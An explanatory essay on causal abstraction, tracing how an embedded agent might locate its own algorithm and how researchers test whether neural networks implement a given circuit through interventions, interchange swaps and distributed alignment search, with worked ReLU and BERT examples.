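# Causal abstraction as a test of which algorithm a neural network runs, and at what level

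## An agent that must find itself in a physical world

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple description of how a system works correctly summarizes a more detailed one. It grew out of research on causal models. Researchers use it to test whether a trained neural network runs a particular algorithm, and some philosophers now propose it as an account of what it takes for any physical thing, such as a brain or a chip, to run a computation.

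An agent that reasons about a world it is part of has to work out which physical process or processes in that world are itself, a problem called self-location. One answer is that the agent is wherever its algorithm runs, but this helps only if there is a fact about which algorithm is the agent's. Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to say what such a fact would consist in.

### Colours and tiles

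*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) sets up the problem with a toy agent, Cai. Cai receives a stream of colours (cyan, yellow, magenta) in groups of four: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. It must predict the next group. Cai assumes that the world is a three-by-three grid of black, white or gray tiles, and that each tile changes from one moment to the next depending on the tiles beside it. It takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. The four colours in a group come from its neighbours to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

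Suppose Cai had a complete physical hypothesis, a candidate description of the whole physical world, including Cai. It would list the shade of every tile at every moment, but it would not predict the colours Cai sees, because the tiles are black, white or gray and Cai's data are in cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, a rule linking states in the physical hypothesis to its own percepts or computations. For example, a bridge hypothesis might include "I am the middle tile, and a black neighbour looks cyan to me."

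Bensinger then gives two hypotheses that both fit the data, each pairing physical laws with a bridge. In Hypothesis A the bridge is uniform: black appears as cyan, white as yellow, and gray as magenta. Its physics needs two laws, each with an exception. Hypothesis B has a single law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge is not uniform, because a gray tile to the north appears cyan to Cai, as if it were black. The two differ on physical facts. In the third group, CYCM, the northern reading is cyan, so the northern tile was black at that moment under A and gray under B. The hypotheses also predict different colours from here on.

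So an agent can move complexity from its physics into its bridge, or back again, and either move can lead it to a false picture of the world. Bensinger points out that with unlimited freedom in the bridge, Cai could hold that the universe is one apricot whose atoms each connect by a separate rule to some elaborate experience. If Cai insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states.

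In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger uses the title phrase for the general problem of building a prediction method that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it posits. The best-known idealised reasoners do not do this. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI adds actions and rewards to that scheme. Both put a hard boundary between reasoner and world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, in the sense that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and studies a variant in which the same rules have to explain both the agent's actions and its percepts.

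*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) takes the opposite starting point, treating the environment as a universal computer and the agent as an algorithm that this computer simulates through its own state transitions. The agent is therefore part of the world by construction. The theorist, who stands outside that world, already knows which algorithm the agent is, whereas Cai does not start with that knowledge.

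### Being wherever one's algorithm runs

Cai's picture of itself as one black tile must be incomplete, because a tile with three possible shades has no room for the computations that Cai performs. Either those computations happen outside the grid, or the world is richer than Cai thinks and some larger causal pattern in it carries them out. So Cai needs a bridge to its own hardware as well as to its surroundings. On simple hardware, this bridge might be short. An AI that put its own transistors under a microscope would find positive and negative voltages, and would only have to work out which voltage corresponds to an internal 1.

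Writing such a bridge separately for every possible body takes a lot of work. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think the bridge would probably take more information to specify than the laws of physics. They add that a bridge to a random clump of dust in outer space is about as hard to specify as a bridge to a robot, so an agent that has to learn its bridge from scratch would start out thinking it about as likely to be located in the dust as in the robot.

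The alternative is for the agent to look for its own program. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent's hypotheses jointly cover the physical state of the world and the outputs of all programs. Roughly, the physical world runs a program when nobody could change the program's output while leaving the physical facts as they are. The agent then finds itself by working out on which inputs the world runs the agent's source code. In a comment on Bensinger's post, cousin_it describes a similar, informal approach for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which picks a whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. Such an agent has a description of its own program and a description of the world as another, much bigger program. It tries to prove what the world would do if its own program implemented a given mapping. Along the way it discovers transistors, without having been told about them,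 by noticing that certain events in the world can serve as "inputs" and "outputs", with exactly the dependence between them that its own program has.

This bridge has the advantage of staying the same when the agent moves to new hardware, and if the world contains several copies of the agent, the search can find all of them. Decision theory gives another reason to use it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends a theory in which an agent chooses the output of its decision function, not merely one physical act. If a twin elsewhere runs the same function, the twin's output varies with the agent's as a matter of logic, without any causal link. An agent that reasons this way needs to know where its function runs, because its choice controls what happens in those places.

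But all of this assumes that the agent can write its algorithm down, which is reasonable for a program that a person typed but not for a trained neural network. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody specifies a procedure for getting them. Another commenter under the post saw part of the difficulty, noting that to find out why a particular network failed at a discrimination task, one probably has to examine the trained network as well as the code that defines its units and learning rule.

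An agent that examines its own network could take "this" in the sentence "I am wherever this runs" to mean any of three things. It could mean the full list of multiplications and additions, weight by weight. The network does run that algorithm, but a copy with slightly rounded weights would not. It could mean a coarser procedure that the arithmetic carries out, if anyone can find one. Or it could mean only the network's input-output behaviour, in which case a giant table of stored answers would also qualify. All three describe the same network, and the phrase "my algorithm" could refer to any of them.

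### Causal models and a circuit of four inputs

Comparing such descriptions requires a common format. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of its parent variables. A variable without parents has a constant value. If no chain of dependence loops back on itself, we can run the model by starting with the parentless variables and working forward, which gives every variable exactly one value.

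An intervention replaces a variable's function. The new function is usually a constant, which holds the variable at a chosen value regardless of its parents, but an intervention can also substitute a different non-constant function or give the variable different parents. Interventions make the model causal because we can use them to work out what would have happened if some part had been different, which we cannot do from a record of past states alone.

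The standard example is a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of them 0 or 1. Two further variables make comparisons, and a last one compares the comparisons:

- B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise
- B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise

The task behind it comes from comparative psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

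Give the circuit the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0. The first two match, so B1 is 1. The last two differ, so B2 is 0. The comparisons disagree and C is 0. Now run it again on the same inputs while holding B2 at 1:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second run A3 and A4 still differ, but flipping either one no longer changes C, which stays at 1.

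The middle of the circuit matters because two circuits can produce the same outputs in different ways. Consider a rival that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compares those results. On zeros and ones, it gives the same output as the original for all sixteen possible inputs, because both output 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. Observing inputs and outputs therefore can't distinguish the two circuits, but an intervention can. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both output 1. If we hold the second comparison at 1 in each, the original still outputs 1 because its first comparison gives 1, while the rival outputs 0 because its first comparison gives 0.

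A level here is a choice of which variables to use in stating a system's algorithm, and which distinctions among their values to keep. The circuit with B1 and B2 is one level. A coarser level omits B1 and B2 and has C depend directly on the four inputs through a table of sixteen rows. At that level, the original and its rival are the same algorithm.

A feedforward network, in which values pass through the layers in one direction only, is already a causal model. Each unit is a variable, its parents are units in the previous layer, and its function is a weighted sum followed by a fixed function. Geiger and colleagues use a small network with thirteen units: four inputs, two hidden layers of four, and one output. Its fixed function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and the second computes ReLU(x2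 − x1), so when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, their values are 1 and 0. To intervene, a researcher overwrites a unit's value during a run and lets the later layers compute from the new value. The researcher doesn't have to guess the causal structure, because it consists of the wiring and the weights. With a brain, someone would first have to propose a causal model and argue for it. Geiger and colleagues hold that any precise claim about a physical object running a computation has to begin with that step.

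The same goes for an agent's physical hypotheses. Cai's grid is a causal model if each tile at each moment is a variable whose parents are among the tiles a moment earlier. Self-location then becomes a question about two causal models. The low-level model is the world as the agent's physical hypothesis describes it, or part of it, such as a network running on a chip, and the high-level model is the algorithm. The low-level system implements the algorithm, in the sense that Geiger and colleagues want to make precise, when one can read the algorithm's variables off the system's states so that interventions on the system have the effects the algorithm predicts.

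### Membership and selection

Discussions of "the algorithm a system runs" tend to merge two questions. The first, membership, is whether a given algorithm belongs to the set of algorithms the system implements. The second, selection, is which algorithm in that set is the system's own.

The set of physical systems that count as running an agent's algorithm can be too large. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton (a machine that steps through a finite list of states). MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a process runs until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs. If the set contains everything, an agent looking for its algorithm will find it in every physical system, including rocks.

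A stricter test of membership would exclude the rocks, but it would not by itself solve the problem of selection. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir examines theories of implementation designed to escape Putnam's conclusion and argues that they still allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. He worries that if running the right automaton is enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, hold that it is often indeterminate what function a computing system computes, and that philosophers have conflated two separate kinds of indeterminacy, one of which concerns how to characterise the system's behaviour in functional terms.

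The gap appears even without exotic automata. Any system that implements the four-input circuit also implements the sixteen-row table, because the table is the circuit with B1 and B2 left out, and every intervention on the remaining variables has the same result in both. Both implementations are genuine, and neither relies on a strange mapping or a trick of interpretation.

This difference matters for self-location. Suppose an agent whose whole thinking is the four-input circuit sits beside a box that stores sixteen answers and looks up the right one. The box is a second copy of the agent if the agent's algorithm is the table, but not if it is the circuit, because nothing in the box corresponds to B1 or B2. Even if the agent knew every physical fact about itself and the box, and every correct answer about membership, it would still have to decide which algorithm to search for.

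## When an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network

To check whether a network runs a given circuit, we need one rule for reading the circuit's variables off the network's state and another for which operations on the network count as interventions on those variables. The proposed definitions of an exact match differ mainly in how freely we may choose these two rules.

### Translating before or after the intervention

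Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced one of the most general definitions, the exact transformation. It uses two maps. One of them, written τ, takes each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model, where a state is a value for every variable. The other, written ω, takes interventions on the low-level model to interventions on the high-level model. Call the low-level model L and the high-level model H, and let Run(L_i) be the state that L reaches under intervention i. Then τ and ω form an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

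τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the detailed system, run it, and translate its final state. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the simple model with it. Both must give the same state of the simple model. Geiger and colleagues state the condition this way for models without randomness. In the original version, each side is a probability distribution over states.

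A model of heart disease that contains only total cholesterol is not an exact transformation of one that contains LDL and HDL, the two kinds of cholesterol that make up the total. LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease, so a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total and opposite results. No high-level intervention that sets total cholesterol to a given value matches both diets. When doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, raising it seemed to increase the risk in some studies and lower it in others.

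The map ω must meet two further conditions. It must reach every intervention on H, because otherwise H would describe manipulations that nobody could carry out on the real system. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention consists of another plus something extra, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. For example, suppose X1 is normally 1, X2 varies at random, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. Holding X2 at 0 makes the sum 1, so we might pair it with "hold the sum at 1", and pair holding both X1 and X2 at 0 with "hold the sum at 0". All the predictions would be correct, but the pairing would not preserve order. Someone who has already fixed X2 at 0 can go on to fix X1 at 0 as well, but in the high-level model they would have to release the sum from 1 before holding it at 0.

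Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which interventions we allow. Suppose one group of variables feeds into another by weighted sums. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can replace each group with its average if every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second group and we only intervene on whole groups. If we also allow interventions that fix a single variable, the rest of its group keeps varying. The average then varies too, so no intervention on the average corresponds to fixing that variable.

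### Less freedom in choosing the maps

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is far too permissive, and they tighten it step by step. Their most extreme counterexample uses two unrelated models. Neither allows any interventions, and each has only one starting condition with nonzero probability, so each has only one possible outcome. If τ maps every state of one model to the outcome of the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other. To rule this out, they require the models to match under every probability distribution over starting conditions, which they call a uniform transformation.

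That still allows too many choices of ω. For example, two models can have the same binary variables, X1 and X2. In the copying model, X2 always takes the value of X1. In the independent model, X1 and X2 are causally unrelated. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value at once in the independent model. Either way we get two zeros or two ones, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 in only one of them. The map τ leaves the values unchanged, and the problem comes from ω, which pairs "set X1 to 0" with "set X1 and X2 to 0".

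So Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of choosing it separately. A low-level intervention is compatible with the low-level states in which the variables it sets have the values it gives them. Applying τ to each of these states gives a set of high-level states. If this is exactly the set compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise, ω is undefined for the low-level intervention.

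The requirements also rule out high-level models that contain detail with no counterpart in the low-level model. For example, any model could be given an extra switch variable that influences every other variable, so that the model works as before when the switch is on and behaves arbitrarily when it is off. If τ maps every low-level state to a high-level state with the switch on, the arbitrary behavior never appears in any comparison. Requiring τ to reach every high-level state excludes this case. A match that meets all of these requirements is a τ-abstraction.

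A strong abstraction must also give every possible high-level intervention a low-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give an example that fails this requirement, using a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels. The high-level model has two variables: the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. If we make the whole upper half black, for example, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. We can set both counts together by setting pixels, but we can't set one count and leave the other free to take any value. The two-count model is a τ-abstraction of the grid, but not a strong one.

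Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion, and the one Beckers and Halpern expect to come up most often in practice. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, no two clusters overlap, and the value of each high-level variable depends only on its own cluster. τ ignores low-level variables that belong to no cluster. In a network, we can then point to the units that make up B1 and to a different set of units that make up B2. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong abstraction without this property can have a τ so entangled that it gives little idea of how the network works.

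### The network with thirteen units

The equality circuit is a constructive abstraction of Geiger and colleagues' small ReLU network. The circuit has four inputs, two comparisons (B1 and B2), and a third comparison, C, which compares the results of the first two. We can check the abstraction by hand when every input is 0 or 1.

The first hidden layer has two units for each pair of inputs. For the first pair they compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and for the other pair ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). At most one unit of each two is above zero, so their sum is the distance between the two inputs. Call this sum p for the first pair and q for the other. If x1 equals x2, then p is 0, and otherwise p is 1. The four units of the second hidden layer compute ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit weights these four by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and applies ReLU again:

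y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The clusters are as follows:

- A1 to A4 are the four input units.
- B1 is the first two units of the first hidden layer. It is 1 if their values are equal and 0 if they are not.
- B2 is the other two units of that layer, with the same rule.
- C is the output unit. It is 1 if the output is zero or less, and 0 otherwise.
- The second hidden layer belongs to no cluster.

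For the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the first hidden layer has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, so p is 0 and q is 1. The second hidden layer has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The rules above map these values to B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0, the same values the circuit gives.

Next we swap in the value of B1 from a different input, 1, 0, 0, 0. On that input, the first two hidden units are 1 and 0, which we read as B1 = 0. We run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0 again, but overwrite those two units with 1 and 0. Both p and q are now 1. The second hidden layer is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the weighted sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so C is 1. In the circuit, setting B1 to 0 while B2 is 0 also makes C 1.

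| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | B1, B2, C read off the network | B1, B2, C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B1 swapped to 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

One successful swap doesn't prove the general claim, but we can prove it by checking the possible values of p and q. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on p and q, and each is always 0 or 1, even when we copy in values from another run. The output is 0 if they are equal and 0.01 if they differ. So C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, for all sixteen inputs and for every swap of B1, B2 or both.

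The minus signs in front of the 0.99s are necessary because, with plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 instead of 0, and the network would get the task wrong. A larger hand-built network for the same task in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also subtracts these two terms.

The match can fail if we force both of B1's units to 1. They are equal, so the rule gives B1 = 1, but p is now 2. If A3 equals A4, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and C is 0, although the circuit gives 1. No input made of zeros and ones puts both units at 1, so we can leave the rule undefined for that combination. Beckers and Halpern do not permit this, because their maps have to cover all values, but *Causal Abstraction* does. If we leave the rule undefined there, the claim that the network runs the circuit concerns internal states that the network can reach by itself.

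The second hidden layer shows why the test has to involve interventions. Its third unit always equals p, so we can read B1 off it without error, but the unit cannot serve as B1. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the whole second layer is zero. If we overwrite the third unit with 1, the weighted sum is −0.99, so the output stays at 0 and C stays at 1. In the circuit, setting B1 to 0 while B2 is 1 changes C to 0. Overwriting the third unit doesn't change C because the other units have already computed |p − q| from the original comparison.

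*Causal Abstraction* shows that any such grouping breaks down into three operations. The first drops variables, here the second hidden layer. The second merges several variables into one, here the two units for each pair. The third merges values, so the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B1 = 0. The two units also encode which input is larger, but the circuit leaves this out.

### Re-describing the units before grouping them

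Someone built that network so that B1 would have its own units. Training tends to spread a piece of information over many units, with each unit helping to represent several pieces at once. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the equality task found no grouping of its hidden units that matched the circuit. They did find a match after rotating the space of a hidden layer, which means describing the layer's state along a tilted set of axes.

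A translation is a reversible re-description of a model's states in new variables, and a rotation is one kind. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example in which two binary inputs feed two hidden units, and the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The hidden units hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so neither unit is a copy of either input. Inputs (1, 1) produce roughly 1.28 and 0.60, and inputs (0, 1) produce roughly 0.34 and 0.94. Rotating the axes back gives two new variables that are exact copies of the inputs, and the output is 1 when they add up to 2.

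To intervene on a translated variable, we translate the units' values into the new variables, overwrite the one we want to change, and translate back. In the example, changing the first copy from 1 to 0 while the other stays at 1 changes both units, the first from 1.28 to 0.34 and the second from 0.60 to 0.94.

Every translation is an exact transformation of the original model. The translated model's functions translate a state back, apply the old functions, and translate the result forward again. When we compare a run of the old model with a run of the new one, each backward translation cancels a forward one, so the two runs match.

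Given a class of allowed translations, a high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a low-level model if it is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model after some translation in the class. If the only allowed translation is the one that changes nothing, this is the same as constructive abstraction. Adding translations to the class makes the condition easier to meet.

### A circuit with no B2

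Geiger and colleagues show how far this can go with another circuit. It has the same four inputs and three further variables:

- D1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise
- D2 = 1 if the two pairs match in the same way (both same or both different), and 0 otherwise
- C = D2

D2 depends directly on all four inputs. Nothing depends on D1, and no variable compares A3 with A4.

We can re-describe this circuit by renaming D1 as B1 and replacing D2 with a variable B2 that is 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This is a legitimate translation because we can undo it, since D2 is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. D1 is the result of the first comparison and D2 is whether the two comparisons agree, so B2 is the result of the second comparison. C, which was a copy of D2, is now 1 if B1 equals B2, so the re-described circuit matches the equality circuit variable for variable.

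To hold B1 at 0, we might try holding D1 at 0. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, this has no effect on the output, and it changes B2 by accident:

| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 | D1 | D2 | C | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only D1 held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row needs two changes at once. We hold D1 at 0, and we replace D2's function with one that ignores A1 and A2 and gives 1 if A3 and A4 differ. To hold B1 at 1 instead, we hold D1 at 1 and let D2 be 1 if A3 and A4 match. But if an earlier intervention has fixed B2, D2 has to become a constant, so the right replacement depends on the functions the circuit has when we intervene. *Causal Abstraction* calls this kind of operation an interventional. It takes the model's existing functions and returns new ones, whereas an ordinary intervention ignores the function it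 replaces.

This looks unnatural because changing B1 here means rewiring the circuit so that D2 stops depending on half of its inputs. In the ReLU network, changing B1 only meant writing new values into two units. Geiger and colleagues accept that B1 does not correspond to any set of this circuit's states, and they conclude that we have to think of the operation itself as carrying B1.

The example applies to the box of sixteen stored answers, which is not a copy of the agent beside it if the agent's algorithm is the equality circuit. Suppose we add a lamp to the box that lights up when the first two inputs match and is connected to nothing else. With the lamp as D1 and the stored answer as D2, the box becomes the circuit above, and a reversible re-description turns it into the agent's algorithm. Without the lamp this fails, because the box has six binary variables and 64 states, the equality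 circuit has seven variables and 128 states, and no map from 64 states can reach all 128. Whether the box counts as a copy of the agent would then depend on a lamp that has no effect on any answer.

### Implementation, relative to a class of translations

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of translations. They see this as a precise version of the older idea that a physical system runs a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's. They credit that idea to David Chalmers and others.

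They leave the class of re-descriptions open, and most of the difficult cases depend on which class is chosen. The lamp box, for example, passes only if the class contains the re-description that computes B2 from D1 and D2. A class restricted to rotations or other linear maps would exclude it, because no weighted sum of two bits gives 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the class is unrestricted, then under mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

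Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even very permissive classes. Their main argument is that if an algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a system, then for every question of the form "what would happen if this variable had that value?", some operation on the system produces the answer the algorithm predicts. If causal explanation is only about manipulation and such what-if questions, it is hard to see what the algorithm lacks as an explanation of the system.

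The operations that come from a translation behave like ordinary interventions in two important ways. If we intervene on two different variables, the order makes no difference, and if we intervene twice on the same variable, only the later intervention counts. Arbitrary operations on a model may not have these properties. For example, applying "make this variable the opposite of whatever it would have been" twice restores the original value, so the second operation doesn't simply override the first. The rewiring of D2 is awkward, but it has both properties.

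There is a strong intuition that the circuit without B2 does not really run the equality algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to our sense of what makes a good explanation. We usually want to know what the system would do with inputs we haven't tried, rather than explain a fixed list of sixteen answers, and an algorithm that we can find only by rewiring the system is unlikely to help with that. On their view, the circuit still implements the algorithm, but saying so explains little about the circuit.

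This reply works better for a scientist than for an agent trying to locate itself. A scientist can accept that the lamp box implements the algorithm but ignore it as unhelpful. An agent that takes itself to be wherever its algorithm runs has to count every true implementation, helpful or not, as a place where it is. For self-location, the allowed translations must therefore be chosen before anyone wants an explanation, because they determine how many copies of the agent there are.

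### A relation between two models

Each of these definitions is a yes-or-no test applied to a pair of models and the maps between them, so none of them can identify an algorithm from a network alone. Rubenstein and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model", and that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a given model.

The thirteen-unit network is an exact abstraction of itself, since a map that changes nothing is an exact transformation. The equality circuit is also an exact abstraction of the network, and so is the table of sixteen answers, which we get by leaving both hidden layers out of every cluster. The table is also an abstraction of the circuit, and a chain of exact transformations is itself exact, so the three form a sequence from more detail to less. But the definitions give no reason to prefer one of the three over the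 others.

Once we allow translations, two different models can be abstractions of each other, so that neither is the higher-level description. Beckers and Halpern held that this should not happen, since an abstraction is supposed to be a higher-level description. But if we allow the re-description and its reverse, the equality circuit and the circuit without B2 are each an abstraction-under-translation of the other. *Causal Abstraction* treats such models as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up, which is reasonable if the question is what we can predict and control. However, the two circuits differ in whether anything inside them compares A3 with A4, and someone asking which algorithm the system runs would probably want to know that.

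Scoring how closely a network and an algorithm agree does not help with this, because the network itself, the equality circuit and the table of sixteen answers would all get a perfect score. *Causal Abstraction* also defines such a score, which it calls approximate abstraction, and researchers need it because trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly.

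## Testing the match by swapping internal states

We could prove that the thirteen-unit network runs the equality circuit because everything after its first hidden layer depends on just two numbers. Such a proof is seldom possible for trained networks. Their hidden states are long lists of numbers, nobody knows beforehand which numbers carry which variable, and there are far too many possible interventions to try them all. Researchers therefore test a sample of interventions, usually by copying in a value from another run, as we did with B1.

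### Copying a value from another run

An interchange intervention replaces an internal value during one input's run with the value it takes on another input. The first input is the base and the second is the source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three digits. Their hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits, then adds the third to the result. The algorithm therefore has an intermediate variable S for the first sum, and they guess that some location L in the network holds it. The test goes as follows:

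1. Choose a base input, say 1, 2, 3, and a source input, say 4, 5, 6.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note that S is 9. Then run it on the base while holding S at 9. It gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on the source and record the state at L. Then run it on the base, overwrite L with the recorded state, and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the two outputs. The swap succeeds if the network also gives 12.
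5. Repeat this with other pairs. The share of swaps that succeed is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Three digits allow a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs, so in this case we could try every swap.

The test is practical because it needs only L's state from a run in which S was 9, not an understanding of how L encodes 9. But it compares only outputs, so it is weaker than the exact definitions, which also require the internal variables to agree. If an algorithm contains a variable that never affects its output, like the lamp on the box of stored answers, the test will accept any part of the network that doesn't affect the output as a match for that variable.

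### Sentence pairs in BERT

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to BERT, a language model several generations older than today's. BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine quantifiers, negations and adjectives. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of the hardest test set right, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%.

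The dataset's designers had labelled the sentences with a procedure that compares matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. For each step, Geiger and colleagues built an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. They then tried dozens of places in BERT that might hold that variable.

The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, ran all one million ordered swaps between them, and looked for the largest subset in which every swap succeeded in both directions. At least one swap in the subset also had to change the algorithm's answer, so that a variable with no effect on the answer could not pass. They reported the size of this subset rather than an average. For the object noun phrases, it contained 383 examples in BERT and 7 in the LSTM. BERT's subsets for the other steps ranged from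 55 to 214 examples.

The match is exact within those 383 examples, but the search picked them because they match, and the algorithm has no such support on the other 617. Its closest rival, a variant whose variable also includes the subject noun of the first sentence, reached 372, so the result separates the two only narrowly. The contrast with the LSTM is much more convincing.

The same experiment compared swapping with probing, which trains a small classifier to read a variable from the network's hidden states. The probes found the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. So at most of the locations where a probe can read the relation, BERT does not use it in the way the algorithm requires.

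### Searching for the right rotation

That study tested only whole hidden states, each at one layer and one word, so it could miss variables that only a rotation separates. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show the problem with a network like the rotated one in the last section, but rotated in the opposite direction. Its two hidden units have the values −0.34 and 0.94 on the inputs 0, 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the inputs 1, 1. The network answers "true" if the two values add up to more than 1.8.

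Suppose we treat the first unit as the first input and copy its value from the second run into the first run. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the same swap in the algorithm makes both inputs 1 and the output "true". If we rotate the two values by 20 degrees before swapping and rotate them back afterwards, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every swap.

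Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher first fixes the network, the algorithm, the layer to examine, and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables. The search adjusts only the rotation, a matrix R, by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm with the corresponding swap, and use its output as the target.
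2. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and multiply each hidden state by R.
3. In the rotated base state, overwrite the variable's dimensions with the values from the rotated source state.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R, and let the network finish its run.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target, which is small when the network gives the target answer a high probability. Change R slightly to make it smaller.

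In symbols, if h_b and h_s are the hidden states on the base and the source, the network continues from

R⁻¹(P₀ R h_b + P₁ R h_s)

P₁ keeps the variable's dimensions and sets the others to zero, and P₀ does the reverse. To swap several variables at once, we draw a source and add a term for each variable. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the sampled inputs. After training, we no longer use the loss and instead count how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

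*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with a general reversible function, which need not be linear, in place of the rotation. Some of the function's output dimensions can be set aside for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

The search can start only after someone proposes an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first guess what the network computes and then look for where it does so. An agent could use the search to check a guess about its own algorithm, but it would have to get the guess from somewhere else.

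### Perfect scores in small networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the equality task, using random vectors as the objects instead of zeros and ones. The networks solved the task perfectly. The researchers then tested three algorithms that also solve it perfectly but compute different things along the way. Swaps unrelated to the algorithm score about 0.50.

| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation, layer 1 | Learned rotation, layer 2 | Groups of units, layer 1 |
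|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The first two columns give the best result across several network sizes and subspace sizes. The last column gives the best result from searching groups of neighbouring units without rotation. Each learned score is the best of three training runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured it on the data that trained the rotation, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

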